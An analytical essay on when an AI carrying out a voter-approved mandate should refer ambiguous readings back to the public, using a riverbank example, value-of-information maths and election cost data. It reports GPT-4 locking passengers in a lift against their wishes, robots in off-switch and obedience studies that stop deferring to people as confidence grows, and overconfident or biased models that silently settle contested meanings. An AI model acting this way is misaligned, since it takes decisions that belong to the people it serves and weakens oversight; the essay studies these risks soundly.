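# How often an AI should refer ambiguities back to a deciding public

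## What it means to refer an unclear mandate back to the public

Referring an ambiguity back to the public means asking the people who voted for an instruction which of its possible meanings should apply, before anyone acts on one of them. This is needed when a public votes on a text and an AI system carries it out, because no text short enough to vote on covers everything that happens afterwards. How often the AI should ask is hard to settle. An AI that never asks ends up deciding what the public meant, but every question takes time and money, the way it is asked can bias the answer, and voters who face too many questions may start approving whatever the AI suggests.

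Suppose a city of 200,000 people votes to "keep the riverbank open to all" and has an AI manage the land, including permits, repairs and requests. A group of traders applies to hold a night market there, with a ticket booth at the entrance. Whether the AI may allow it depends on what "open" means. On reading A, the city may not bar anyone from the land, for example by restricting it to members or reserving hours for residents, so the AI may allow a market that sells tickets to anyone. On reading B, "open" means free of charge, so the traders must drop the ticket or go elsewhere. Ordinary English supports both readings. People call a museum open to all even if it charges for entry, and they also use the phrase for a footpath that anyone can walk for free.

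The city's decision is the AI's *mandate*, the text or decision by which a public tells the AI what to do. A *reading* is one of the meanings that an unclear mandate allows in a given case. The *deciding public* is the group whose collective decision gives the mandate its authority, which here is the city's electorate, including everyone who voted no. On the traders' application, the AI can make a *referral*, asking the deciding public to choose between A and B before it acts on either. It can use *silent discretion*, choosing a reading and granting or refusing the permit without telling the public there was a choice. Or it can use *disclosed discretion*, choosing and acting in the same way but telling the public about the choice so that people can object.

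Courts mostly exercise their discretion openly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges who find that past cases support several outcomes equally well. These judges choose by appealing to justice, policy or principle, then give reasons that later decision-makers can use. An AI that refuses the night market with a form letter has the same freedom to choose but doesn't have to defend its choice to anyone.

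### Where the doubt comes from

Doubt about a mandate has at least four sources, and they differ in what an answer from the public can deliver.

The night market ballot is vague because "open" has two common meanings and the text does not specify which one applies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which a model could apply to physical harm only or also to emotional and reputational harm, switching unpredictably between the two. When vague wording is the only problem, most voters may well have had the same meaning in mind, and a referral has a fair chance of recovering it.

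Other doubts come from cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose that two years after the vote, a company asks to run delivery robots along the river path, and it is unclear whether "all" includes robots. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, said that anyone who makes rules for the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The voters did not know that the robots were coming, so they never weighed a quiet path against cheaper deliveries. The AI cannot find their intention about robots in the campaign leaflets because they had none, so referring the question back means asking the public for a new decision.

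Clauses can also conflict. Suppose the ballot text had continued "and protect its wildlife". Sand martins dig their nests into the bank each April, and walkers cave them in. Each clause is clear on its own, but in April the AI cannot obey both along the whole bank. Rules written by the public seem prone to this. In Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise run by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. He and colleagues found one proposal that AI should accept people of every race, age, religion and sexual orientation, and another that its training should include no diversity, equity and inclusion principles. The developers filtered out some of the conflicts, but others remained. Lawyers have established ways to handle conflicts, such as a ranking of laws, or a canon under which two truly contradictory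 provisions adopted together both lose their effect. A city ballot will rarely come with either, so the useful question for voters is which clause should give way, and in which months.

Finally, drafters sometimes leave wording open so that a majority can agree. Café owners wanted terraces on the riverbank and walkers wanted none. The campaign needed both groups, so its organisers replaced the sentence about terraces with "open to all", which each side could interpret in its own favour. He and colleagues describe the same thing in legislatures, where drafters can vote for an ambiguous text because each has a preferred reading of it. When a café applies for a terrace, the AI will find that the voters had intentions about terraces, but opposing ones. If it silently uses its own discretion, it will give one camp a victory that the camp could not win at the ballot. A referral would start the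 fight that the organisers avoided, and might break up the majority that passed the mandate. Drafters can also have a more respectable reason for loose wording, which is to leave room to adapt as circumstances change. A public that left a question open for that reason may have wanted somebody else to answer it.

One application can raise several of these doubts at once. Suppose the organisers had left the word "free" off the ballot because half their supporters liked paid events. The night market would then resemble the café terrace, and an AI that treated the doubt as a question of wording would misjudge what it was asking the city to do.

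### How a city differs from a single user

AI agents already ask individual users clarifying questions, and people seem to want them to. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum that six companies supported. They preferred agents that ask users about norms to agents that make assumptions, according to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted cultural tailoring to be based on what users tell the agent rather than on guesses from location or language. These preferences were about questions to one person, so they don't establish that the riverbank AI should put its question to a city, which would take much more effort and from which it would learn much less.

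Asking the public is much slower and more expensive than asking a user, who can answer in ten seconds in the same window. A public vote needs notice, a ballot and a count, which take about as much time and money for a trivial question as for a grave one. If 100,000 residents spend five minutes each on the night market, that adds up to more than 8,000 hours. The AI could instead ask a sample of residents, or AI representatives that each speak for one person, but then the full deciding public doesn't give the answer. It could also save up questions for a joint ballot, which spreads the fixed cost but lengthens the delay, and the traders may lose their season waiting.

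A vote also allows no follow-up conversation. A user can reply, "Free, but I don't mind a ticket on Fridays if children get in for nothing," and the AI can check that it has understood. A ballot yields only totals for the options printed on it, so if most residents would have liked the Friday compromise but it wasn't an option, the AI can't learn that from the totals.

A user usually has a single intention, but the majority that passed a mandate may not, so a referral can select a reading that most of its members didn't intend. Suppose 100,000 people voted on the riverbank mandate and 60,000 said yes. Of those, 35,000 meant free of charge (reading B) and 25,000 meant only that the city would turn nobody away (reading A). The 40,000 opponents never wanted the restriction. In a referral, 30,000 of them pick A because it leaves the city more discretion, and 10,000 pick B. Reading A wins by 55,000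 to 45,000, although most of the mandate's supporters meant B. The result is still legitimate, because the opponents belong to the deciding public and have to live beside the same river. But it is a new decision by the whole city, and it would be false to report it as what the mandate's supporters originally meant.

The answer also binds people who disagreed with it. A user who clarifies a request mostly bears the consequences alone and can take it back a minute later. The result of the night market referral binds the 45,000 who chose B, along with residents who did not vote or were too young to. Bad wording that would be a nuisance to one user can, in a referral, harm thousands of people who had no way to opt out.

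### How far AI systems disagree about one rule

Language models already resolve unclear rules without asking. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not let a human come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in for their own safety, although being locked in a lift could also count as harm. It released them only after the researchers told it in a later prompt that time had passed.

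One dialogue is weak evidence, so the same team measured disagreement on a larger scale. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models and rephrased each as a plain requirement. They drew 5,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as judges. Each judge received one rule, a user's prompt and the chatbot's reply, and classified the reply as compliant or noncompliant. The team ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, then ran the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

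For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required the reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", with fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Some of this is bound to be error. Suppose that each of the five judges misjudged a perfectly clear rule one time in ten, independently of the rest. At least one would still break ranks in about 41% of conversations, so a figure of just over half is less striking than it looks. The 85% figures are much harder to put down to carelessness, because each judge would have to be wrong about one time in three. A likelier explanation is that many of the conversations had nothing to do with equality. Whether a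 reply about a spreadsheet "recognizes" equality depends on whether the rule demands a statement or only forbids a violation, and the wording does not settle that. (Rewording can remove much of this kind of doubt, and He and colleagues tested a method for it.)

The judges' habits of reading mattered as well. To compare them, the team scored the split on each conversation by its Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y),$$

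where $p(y)$ is the share of judges who gave answer $y$. A unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. The researchers then told all five judges to read a rule by the same method, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Average entropy usually fell. For each of the five most disputed rules, it was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no such instruction. Left to themselves, all five leaned towards broad readings overall, but the lean varied by model and by rule. For a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions, most of them leaned narrow. A city that replaced its riverbank AI with another company's model could therefore get a different answer about the night market from the same unchanged mandate.

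In the same paper, the team also had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each rule under twelve methods of interpretation. Its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed, even though that rule had split the panel of five more than almost any other. Their entropy peaked at 0.029, the lowest peak in the team's list of the most stable rules. So if the riverbank AI checks for doubt by rereading the mandate in several ways, it may find none and settle on B, while a different model settles just as firmly on A.

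The five judges were mid-sized models, much weaker than current systems, and stronger models should make fewer plain mistakes. But greater ability will probably not remove the rest of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In it, OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success is objective, but denies that intelligence alone can settle which trade-offs between values a model should make. It expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models become more capable and act more on their own. OpenAI has an interest in defending its rulebook, but the delivery robot and café terrace cases support its view, because even a more capable model cannot discover a common intention that the voters never formed.

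### Who settles such doubts today

AI companies' own staff mostly resolve these ambiguities. OpenAI says it regularly revises its Model Spec, partly to address ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of employees from several departments approves the final text. The public has occasionally had a say. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and adopted some changes itself. The position is similar at Anthropic, where the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds that Claude's constitution explicitly leaves decisions to the company.

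Public input to the rules for AI is occasional and mostly advisory. Engaged California, the state government's programme for consulting residents online, gives an idea of the pace, although it concerns state policy on AI rather than the rules of any one model. Its consultation page, *Impact of AI on work* (2026), shows that residents could respond from 7 May to 2 July, with small-group discussions to follow. The governor's office announced the resulting report on 13 October, in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), and promised that the recommendations would "help guide policy decisions". The process took five months, so traders who applied in May would have waited until autumn for an answer that was not binding.

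*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for measuring how far such exercises are from a real referral. At Level 1, a public process informs whoever holds the power, who remains free to decide. The Californian consultation is at this level. At Level 3, the outcome is binding. At Level 4, the power-holder commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs. An AI that had to consult the city whenever its doubt about the mandate passed a set point would be at Level 4. No study has yet tested an AI that refers questions to an electorate and is bound by the answer, so the evidence on how often to ask has to come from elections, courts, organisations and AI agents that question individual users.

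## When an answer is worth the cost of asking

A question is worth asking when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of asking. In the early 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate that improvement. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into a rule that a language model can apply during a conversation. The paper addresses an agent with one user, but the rule also works for a city, where the costs of asking are very different.

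### The value of asking, step by step

The agent begins with a list of things the user might want. Dong and colleagues write each possibility as $\theta$ and the agent's probability for it as $b(\theta)$. Every available action $a$ has a utility $U(\theta, a)$, a number for how good the action would be if $\theta$ were what the user wanted. The expected utility of an action is its average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

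$$EU(a \mid b) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a).$$

An agent that acts now does best to take the action with the highest expected utility, so acting now is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a EU(a \mid b).$$

Suppose it asks a question $q$ first. Each possible answer $y$ would shift its probabilities from $b$ to $b_y$, and might put a different action on top. The agent can't know which answer it will get, so it finds the best action after each one and averages the results by how likely the answers are:

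$$V_{\text{post}}(b, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y).$$

The value of asking is $V_{\text{post}}(b, q) - V(b)$. The agent asks if this value exceeds the question's cost, $c$. When there are several candidate questions, it picks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most. It recalculates after each answer and acts once no question is worth its cost.

In the riverbank case, the AI assigns probability $p = 0.8$ to reading A (the rule against turning people away binds only the city, so the traders may sell tickets) and 0.2 to reading B (entry must be free). Acting on the wrong reading causes a loss of $L = 100$, whichever reading is wrong. If the AI acts now, it allows the market, and its expected loss is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$.

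If it holds a referral, the city's answer is correct with probability $r = 0.9$, whichever reading is the right one.

| City's answer | Chance of this answer | Chance that A is right, given the answer | AI acts on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 97% | A | 2.7 |
| B | 26% | 31% | B | 30.8 |

Weighted by the chance of each answer, the expected loss after asking is 10, so asking is worth 20 − 10 = 10. The AI now follows the city either way, and goes wrong only when the city does. In general its expected loss falls from $L(1-p)$ to $L(1-r)$, and the value of asking is

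$$L(r - p) \text{ if } r > p, \text{ and zero otherwise.}$$

At $r = 0.8$, the value of asking is zero because neither answer would change the AI's action. An answer of A would confirm what it was already going to do, and an answer of B would bring it to exactly even odds, which gives it no reason to switch.

What counts as a "correct" answer depends on where the doubt came from. If most supporters of the mandate shared a meaning, the vote can miss it, as when 55,000 residents chose A although most of the mandate's supporters had meant B. That possibility lowers $r$. Nobody had an intention about the delivery robots, so the city's answer can't be wrong about one. In that case it makes more sense to set $r$ at 1 and treat $p$ as the AI's forecast of the vote, which makes the value of asking $L(1-p)$. A good enough forecaster could bring that value close to zero, though the public may still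 have a claim to decide the question for reasons unrelated to information.

### What a public vote costs

For a single user, Dong and colleagues charge a small constant cost per question. A city pays in at least three ways, and the condition for asking becomes

$$L(r - p) > F + ntw + dT,$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of holding the vote, $n$ the number of voters, $t$ the hours each one spends, $w$ the value of an hour, $d$ the loss for each day of waiting and $T$ the number of days.

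Huntington Beach, California, provides realistic figures from its June 2025 special election on two public library measures. The city had just over 136,000 registered voters that month, according to LAist's *Huntington Beach library measures A and B headed for defeat*. New University's *Huntington Beach City Council considers children’s access to content* (2025) reported that city staff put the election's cost at 1.2 to 1.3 million dollars. Voters cast 59,727 ballots, a turnout of 43.6 percent, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Registrar of Voters Completes the Canvass of the 2025 Special Election* (2025). That makes $F$ about 20 to 22 dollars per ballot.

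Marking the ballot takes little of a voter's time. In Denver, ballots with nine or ten initiatives and one or two school board races took about four minutes on average, or less than half a minute per item (Center for Tech and Civic Life, 2017). Getting to the polls and reading up on the question take longer, and in some places voters also have to queue. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports that 11% of Election Day voters and 15% of early voters in the 2024 US election waited more than half an hour. Huntington Beach mostly avoided queues because 91% of its voters voted by mail. If 60,000 people each spend ten minutes on a single question and an hour is worth $20, their time is worth $200,000.

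Waiting for the public's answer can also cost money. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *City of Huntington Beach Special Municipal Election Calendar* (2025) shows 98 days between the council's resolution and the vote, and up to 24 more for the council to declare the result. If each day without the night market costs traders and visitors 1,000 dollars, waiting 98 days for the vote costs them 98,000 dollars.

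These costs total around 1.55 million dollars. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, the AI should call a special election only if acting on the wrong reading would cost more than 15.5 million dollars, which is more than any night market is worth.

Adding the question to an already scheduled ballot costs far less. Santa Barbara, a smaller Californian city, set aside 195,000 dollars to put one charter amendment on the June 2026 ballot (City of Santa Barbara, *City Council Approves Charter Amendment Measure for June Special Election*, 2026). Two extra minutes of voting time for each of 60,000 voters would add 40,000 dollars. The council approved the measure 119 days before the vote, so the delay is no shorter, and it can be much longer if the city has just missed an election. On these figures the break-even loss is about 3.5 million dollars, which is still too much for one market.

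But later applications will also depend on the meaning of "open". Ticketed concerts, paid moorings and charity runs with an entry fee raise the same doubt, and an AI that has misread the word will get all of them wrong. If 500 such applications arrive over the life of the mandate and each wrong decision costs 7,000 dollars, $L$ is 3.5 million dollars and the referral just about pays for itself. So the AI should estimate how many later cases an answer would settle before it dismisses a question as too small. It should count only cases that depend on the same reading (the delivery robots don't) and that it would otherwise keep getting wrong. Many complaints after the first market, for example, might correct the misreading for much less than the cost of a referral.

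Irreversible actions raise $L$ too. If the traders want the AI to fell a row of old willows to make room for stalls, a mistake lasts for decades and no later vote can reverse it. Because the two errors are no longer equally bad, the general formula has to replace the short one. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the mandate allows felling, and that the loss is 1,000 if it fells the trees wrongly and 10 if it leaves them wrongly. The expected loss is 50 from felling and 9.5 from leaving them, so the AI should leave them, even though it thinks the mandate probably allows felling. Even a perfect answer would then be worth only 9.5. High stakes are a reason to take a safe option when one exists, but they don't necessarily justify a vote.

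### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

A simpler rule would have the AI ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. Many existing agents work roughly like this. Suppose two questions come up on the riverbank, with $r = 0.99$ and a cost of 50 for asking. A busker wants to put out a hat, and the AI is 85% sure that the mandate allows it. A mistake would cost 1, so an answer is worth 0.14. A marina company wants a thirty-year lease on part of the bank, and the AI is 95% sure that it may sign. A mistake would cost 10,000, so an answer is worth 400. Under the 90% rule, the AI would hold a vote about the busker, even though the answer is worth less than the cost of asking, and sign the lease without a vote, even though that answer is worth more.

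Moving the threshold doesn't help. At 96%, the AI refers the lease question to the city, but it also refers every question about hats, picnics and dog leads on which it is less than 96% sure.

Dong and colleagues give an example of the same failure. A language model played an animal guessing game, where a correct guess earned 1 point, and diagnosed a patient, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. Each question subtracted 0.05 points. With a 90% threshold, the model would have asked 17 questions about the animal, although its guess (an alpaca) was already right after eight. It would have stopped after nine questions about the patient, with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-asking rule stopped after eight questions about the animal and thirteen about the patient, and by then the diagnosis had changed. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the rule, so it doesn't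 show how often the rule helps.

Confidence also doesn't measure what else the AI could do to resolve the doubt. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search its records for the missing information before asking a person or while waiting for a reply. They assign separate penalties to notifying the person, getting the answer and each period of delay. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the campaign's papers settle what "open" meant, and each search finds the passage half the time when it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, and the fourth, if the first three fail, has about 8%. After enough failures, asking becomes the better choice. For the delivery robots, asking is better from the start because there is nothing to find.

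Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, because it can continue that work while the person answers. The riverbank AI could therefore ask the city its question in February and repair paths during the spring, whereas an AI with nothing else to do might search the archive first. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, which sets $r$ at 1.

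### Tests on simulated users

Dong and colleagues tested their rule in four domains: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats, choosing a flight for someone with hidden preferences, and shopping online from a request with the details removed. The agents ran on two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when unsure, and using a confidence threshold. They tuned these competing methods for each task and cost of asking. Their own rule, which they did not tune, matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

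In one setting that combined the animal and medical tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. The rule got 76% of the animals and 78% of the diagnoses right, compared with 59% and 65% for the threshold method. But an agent that used its whole allowance, 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient, scored 14.40. Choosing questions carefully gains little when the penalty for asking is so small. When the penalty was 0.05, that agent scored 6.00 and the rule scored 9.07.

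The results at higher costs are worse, and they matter more for a city because a referral costs far more, relative to the value of most permits, than any question in this experiment. When the team raised the cost to 0.10 with Gemini, the rule scored 1.38 and the best competitor 2.28. At 0.20 the rule scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. An agent following the rule asks only when it expects a net gain, so with accurate probabilities it should not, on average, do worse than by asking nothing. Unless the result was chance, the model was overestimating how much the answers would help.

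Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (September 2026) tested a related method called REVOIR in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. One task used questions with several legitimate meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been remade more than once. Using a small Llama model, they compared REVOIR with a variant that tried only to reduce its own uncertainty. REVOIR's best score for correctness was 0.55, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The variant continued to about nine questions but never scored above 0.54, because it kept clearing up doubts that made no difference to the answer. The model scored 0.49 without asking any questions, so even well-chosen ones improved correctness only modestly.

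The gain was larger in a simulated household, where the agent had to cook while respecting hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given some example users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, while asking roughly five times as many.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to an electorate. The simulated user in the question-answering task was a language model told that it knew exactly what it had meant, so $r$ was close to 1 from the start. The café owners and walkers who passed the riverbank mandate meant opposite things by it, and no simulated user in these experiments had conflicting intentions like theirs.

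The researchers did test an inattentive user, who dismissed questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time, and up to 90% in further runs. REVOIR held up well, but an agent can recognise and ignore such replies, whereas it can't tell from a majority alone whether the public chose the right reading. The value of $r$ may also fall as the AI asks more often, which a constant can't capture.

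Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The readers' verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. Of 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, the readers would have accepted 10, often because the answer looked fine even though it conflicted with the intended meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to later work.

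They prove that, before costs, an answer can never make the expected outcome worse for an agent that always picks the best action. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the agent knows, so the same actions remain available afterwards and are as good as before. This limit matters more for a city than for a user, because a referendum can make actions unavailable or worse. The summer may be over by the time the votes are counted, making the market impossible. The campaign may also divide residents who had never thought about tickets into two angry camps, so that allowing the market after a narrow vote does more harm than allowing it without one. The city would have to count these losses as costs of asking, and they are much harder to estimate than the price of printing ballots.

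### Can the AI's own estimate be trusted?

The most serious objection to the method is that the AI supplies $p$ itself. If it is right 70% of the time but reports 90%, then at $r = 0.9$ and $L = 100$ it calculates that asking is worth 0, when the true value is 20. An overconfident AI therefore fails to ask the questions that most need asking, and the city sees only that it rarely expresses doubt.

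Language models tend to be overconfident. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines a model as well calibrated if predictions it makes with probability $p$ turn out correct about $p$ of the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in models' stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond very little to whether the answer is right. It also cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can make the problem worse. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident. REVOIR found similar behaviour, with ordinary reasoning models asking for very few clarifications at higher reasoning effort. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a city would need evidence of that for its own kind of question.

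Good calibration on average would not be enough either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled the same texts. When two people agreed on a label, the models matched a third person about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%. Suppose four in five of the riverbank AI's cases are clear, the rest are ambiguous, and the AI is right at those rates. It will be right 84% of the time overall. If it reports 84% confidence every time, it will pass a calibration test perfectly but overstate its accuracy by 18 points on the ambiguous cases, which are the ones that might need a referral. With $r = 0.8$ it would never ask, although an answer would be worth 14 in an ambiguous case.

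An AI may also lean towards one reading. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how models settle on a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to decide which library books fell under a law against depictions of "sex acts". They warn that a model that settles on one meaning can replace the user's values with its own and present the result as neutral. A riverbank AI that favours commerce might sincerely put 95% on reading A. The same preference could affect its estimate of $L$ if it thinks a refused market is a disaster and a ticket booth a minor nuisance.

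The city can check the AI's confidence against past answers. Before each referral, the AI gives the city clerk its value of $p$, and after the vote the clerk records which reading won. If readings that the AI rated at 80% win only 60% of the time, the city can adjust the AI's figures downwards. If the shortfall appears only when the AI favours the commercial reading, the city has also found a bias towards that reading.

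Checking stated probabilities against results works for a weather forecaster, who gets a result every day. A city that holds four referrals a year will have only 40 results after a decade. If an AI gives its favoured reading an 80% chance each time and is correct about those odds, that reading should win between 27 and 37 times. If the true chance is only 70%, the total would still fall in that range about seven times in ten. The city will probably have replaced the model within that decade, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

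The record also contains only the questions that the AI chose to refer, so the clerk never sees the errors it made when it was wrongly certain. The city could insist on referring a few random cases that the AI considered clear, but at the prices above it could afford very few. And a vote tests whether the AI can predict what the city would choose now, which may differ from what the mandate meant. If the AI also drafts the ballot question, it may help bring about the result it predicted.

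A record of votes can't be used to check $L$, because once the city has picked a reading, nobody finds out how much loss the other would have caused. An AI that sets $L$ too low will avoid asking, just as one that sets $p$ too high will. The city could fix some of the stakes in the mandate instead of leaving the AI to estimate them, for instance by listing the felling of mature trees and any lease longer than five years as serious losses.

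## Whether the public is owed the question even when the AI is probably right

An AI that asks only to get information will stop asking once it trusts its own guess more than the public's answer, because the value of asking is zero whenever $p$ is at least as high as $r$. AI safety researchers reached the same result while studying how to build a machine that lets people switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Suppose the riverbank AI is 95% sure that the night market fits the mandate. A market that fits is worth 10, one that doesn't is worth −10, and stopping is worth 0. If the AI goes ahead, the expected value is 9. If it waits and residents always judge correctly, they stop only a bad market, and the expected value rises to 9.5. But if residents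 judge correctly only 90% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5, which is less than going ahead. In this example the gain from waiting is $10(r - p)$, where $r$ is the probability that residents judge correctly and $p$ is the AI's probability that the market fits. Even if residents never make a mistake, the gain approaches zero as the AI approaches certainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a person's preferences from orders that were sometimes mistaken. The robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. This helped the person as long as the robot had a complete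 list of the things people might care about, but when the list had gaps, the robot disobeyed too often. A riverbank AI with no concept of quiet would confidently make this error about the delivery robots.

One defence of the public within this framework is that a large electorate is very hard to beat for accuracy. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes, gives this some support. If each of 60,000 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at 49% it is almost certain to be wrong. The result also depends on independence, and voters who have all read the same leaflet don't judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is doubtful when people disagree about values.

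An agent could also care about respecting people's preferences for its own sake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that such an agent would care whether it had defied a request, even if the outcome were the same either way. It would therefore count bypassing the public as a loss even when the public would have agreed with its decision.

### The argument from authority

The case for asking a public that has nothing to teach the AI rests on three premises:

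- The mandate binds the AI because the public decided it.
- Choosing between live readings of the mandate is part of deciding it.
- The public did not authorise the AI to make that choice.

If all three are true, an AI that silently chooses a reading decides something it was not authorised to decide, even if the public would have chosen the same reading. A club treasurer who correctly predicts that the members will approve a purchase still has to wait for their vote.

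Steingrüber and Baum explain why the source of a rule might matter as well as its quality. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and nobody can prove an answer to the others, so whoever sets an AI's rules can't justify them to dissenters just by calling them correct. Democratic approaches try to offer a political justification instead, that everyone affected had a say. An AI that is 95% likely to have found the right reading still lacks that justification, because the residents who prefer the other reading have had no say in the choice.

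Steingrüber and Baum are not convinced by the democratic justification. They think the main danger is coercion, which depends on whether people can go elsewhere. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can switch to another assistant or walk to the shop. Their argument is weak for the riverbank, which has only one manager, so traders who are refused a permit can't apply to a competing AI for the same land.

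They also raise a bootstrapping problem: a vote needs rules about who votes and how, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. This is a serious problem for anyone designing a global process to set AI values, but it matters less here because the AI's mandate came from the same electorate under the same rules. If those rules can't confer authority, the AI has no mandate to interpret.

People may also not accept a decision even if it is correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise authority when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable, and that a decision nobody can explain looks arbitrary even if it is right. The AI could publish its reasons and accept complaints, which would help it appear reasoned and answerable. Authorship is harder, because none of the residents would have made the decision themselves.

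### Where applying a rule becomes deciding it

The weakest premise is that choosing between readings of a mandate is part of deciding it. Applying any rule requires some interpretation. When the AI closes the river path for two hours to mend a railing, it assumes that "open" allows short closures for repairs. If that counts as deciding the mandate, then nobody can carry out a mandate without usurping the public's decision.

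Some interpretations, however, add to a rule. Carpentier's *Constitutionally conforming interpretation in France* describes a 2017 case about a law that let the interior minister put people under house arrest during a state of emergency. The minister could extend the arrest beyond twelve months, three months at a time, with no final limit. The Constitutional Council upheld the law but added three conditions that are not in the text, including that the authorities produce new evidence. A legislature could have debated and rejected each condition, whatever its merits.

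This suggests that the AI can roughly test whether two readings are "live" by asking whether they could have been rival ballot measures with different supporters. "Keep the riverbank open, and free of charge" and "keep the riverbank open, with tickets allowed" could easily have been. Hardly anyone would have campaigned for or against two-hour closures for repairs, so a question about them fails the test. The test leaves borderline cases, but it confines the argument to choices an electorate might have wanted to make.

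Even a choice that is still open may belong to the AI if the voters delegated it. The city clearly authorised the AI to decide ordinary applications when it put the AI in charge of permits, and vague wording can be a way of leaving the details to whoever runs the land. But deliberate delegation can be hard to tell from an oversight. In 2011, 66% of Ohio's voters approved Issue 3, an amendment aimed at the federal requirement to buy health insurance. It banned laws that compel people to take part in a health care system or that prohibit the sale of health care. *Interpreting Initiatives* (Gilbert, 2013) lists some of the questions critics raised about this wording, such as whether it affected school immunisations, workers' compensation, child support and the state's ban on late-term abortions. It is hard to believe that the voters meant to hand the abortion question to judges, or that they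 wanted a separate ballot on each item.

Vague wording alone is poor evidence that the public delegated a choice to the AI. A clause such as "the manager may set reasonable charges" is good evidence, and so is a campaign that openly promised flexibility. But if café owners and walkers agreed on "open to all" because each group expected to win the argument later, they didn't give the AI permission to settle it for them. Even when the public does delegate a choice, that doesn't necessarily permit the AI to make it in secret, just as a city council that lets an official set parking charges still expects to see the charges.

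### When the answer is unclear too

Suppose the city holds the referral and chooses reading B, so entry must be free. The traders then propose free entry with a "suggested donation" of five dollars, or free entry with a charge for every seat. The public's answer now needs interpreting too. If the public must settle every open choice, the city must hold another referral, whose answer may also be unclear.

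French courts have had to deal with this. Carpentier recounts how the Constitutional Council clarified a 2002 law requiring "balanced representation" of women and men on certain university panels, ruling that balance was an objective and could not take precedence over competence. An earlier law used the same phrase for civil service examination boards, but the clarification did not formally cover it. So when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, considered in 2007 whether a board on which only a third of the members were women broke the earlier law, it had to decide for itself how to read the phrase. It adopted the Constitutional Council's reading almost word for word.

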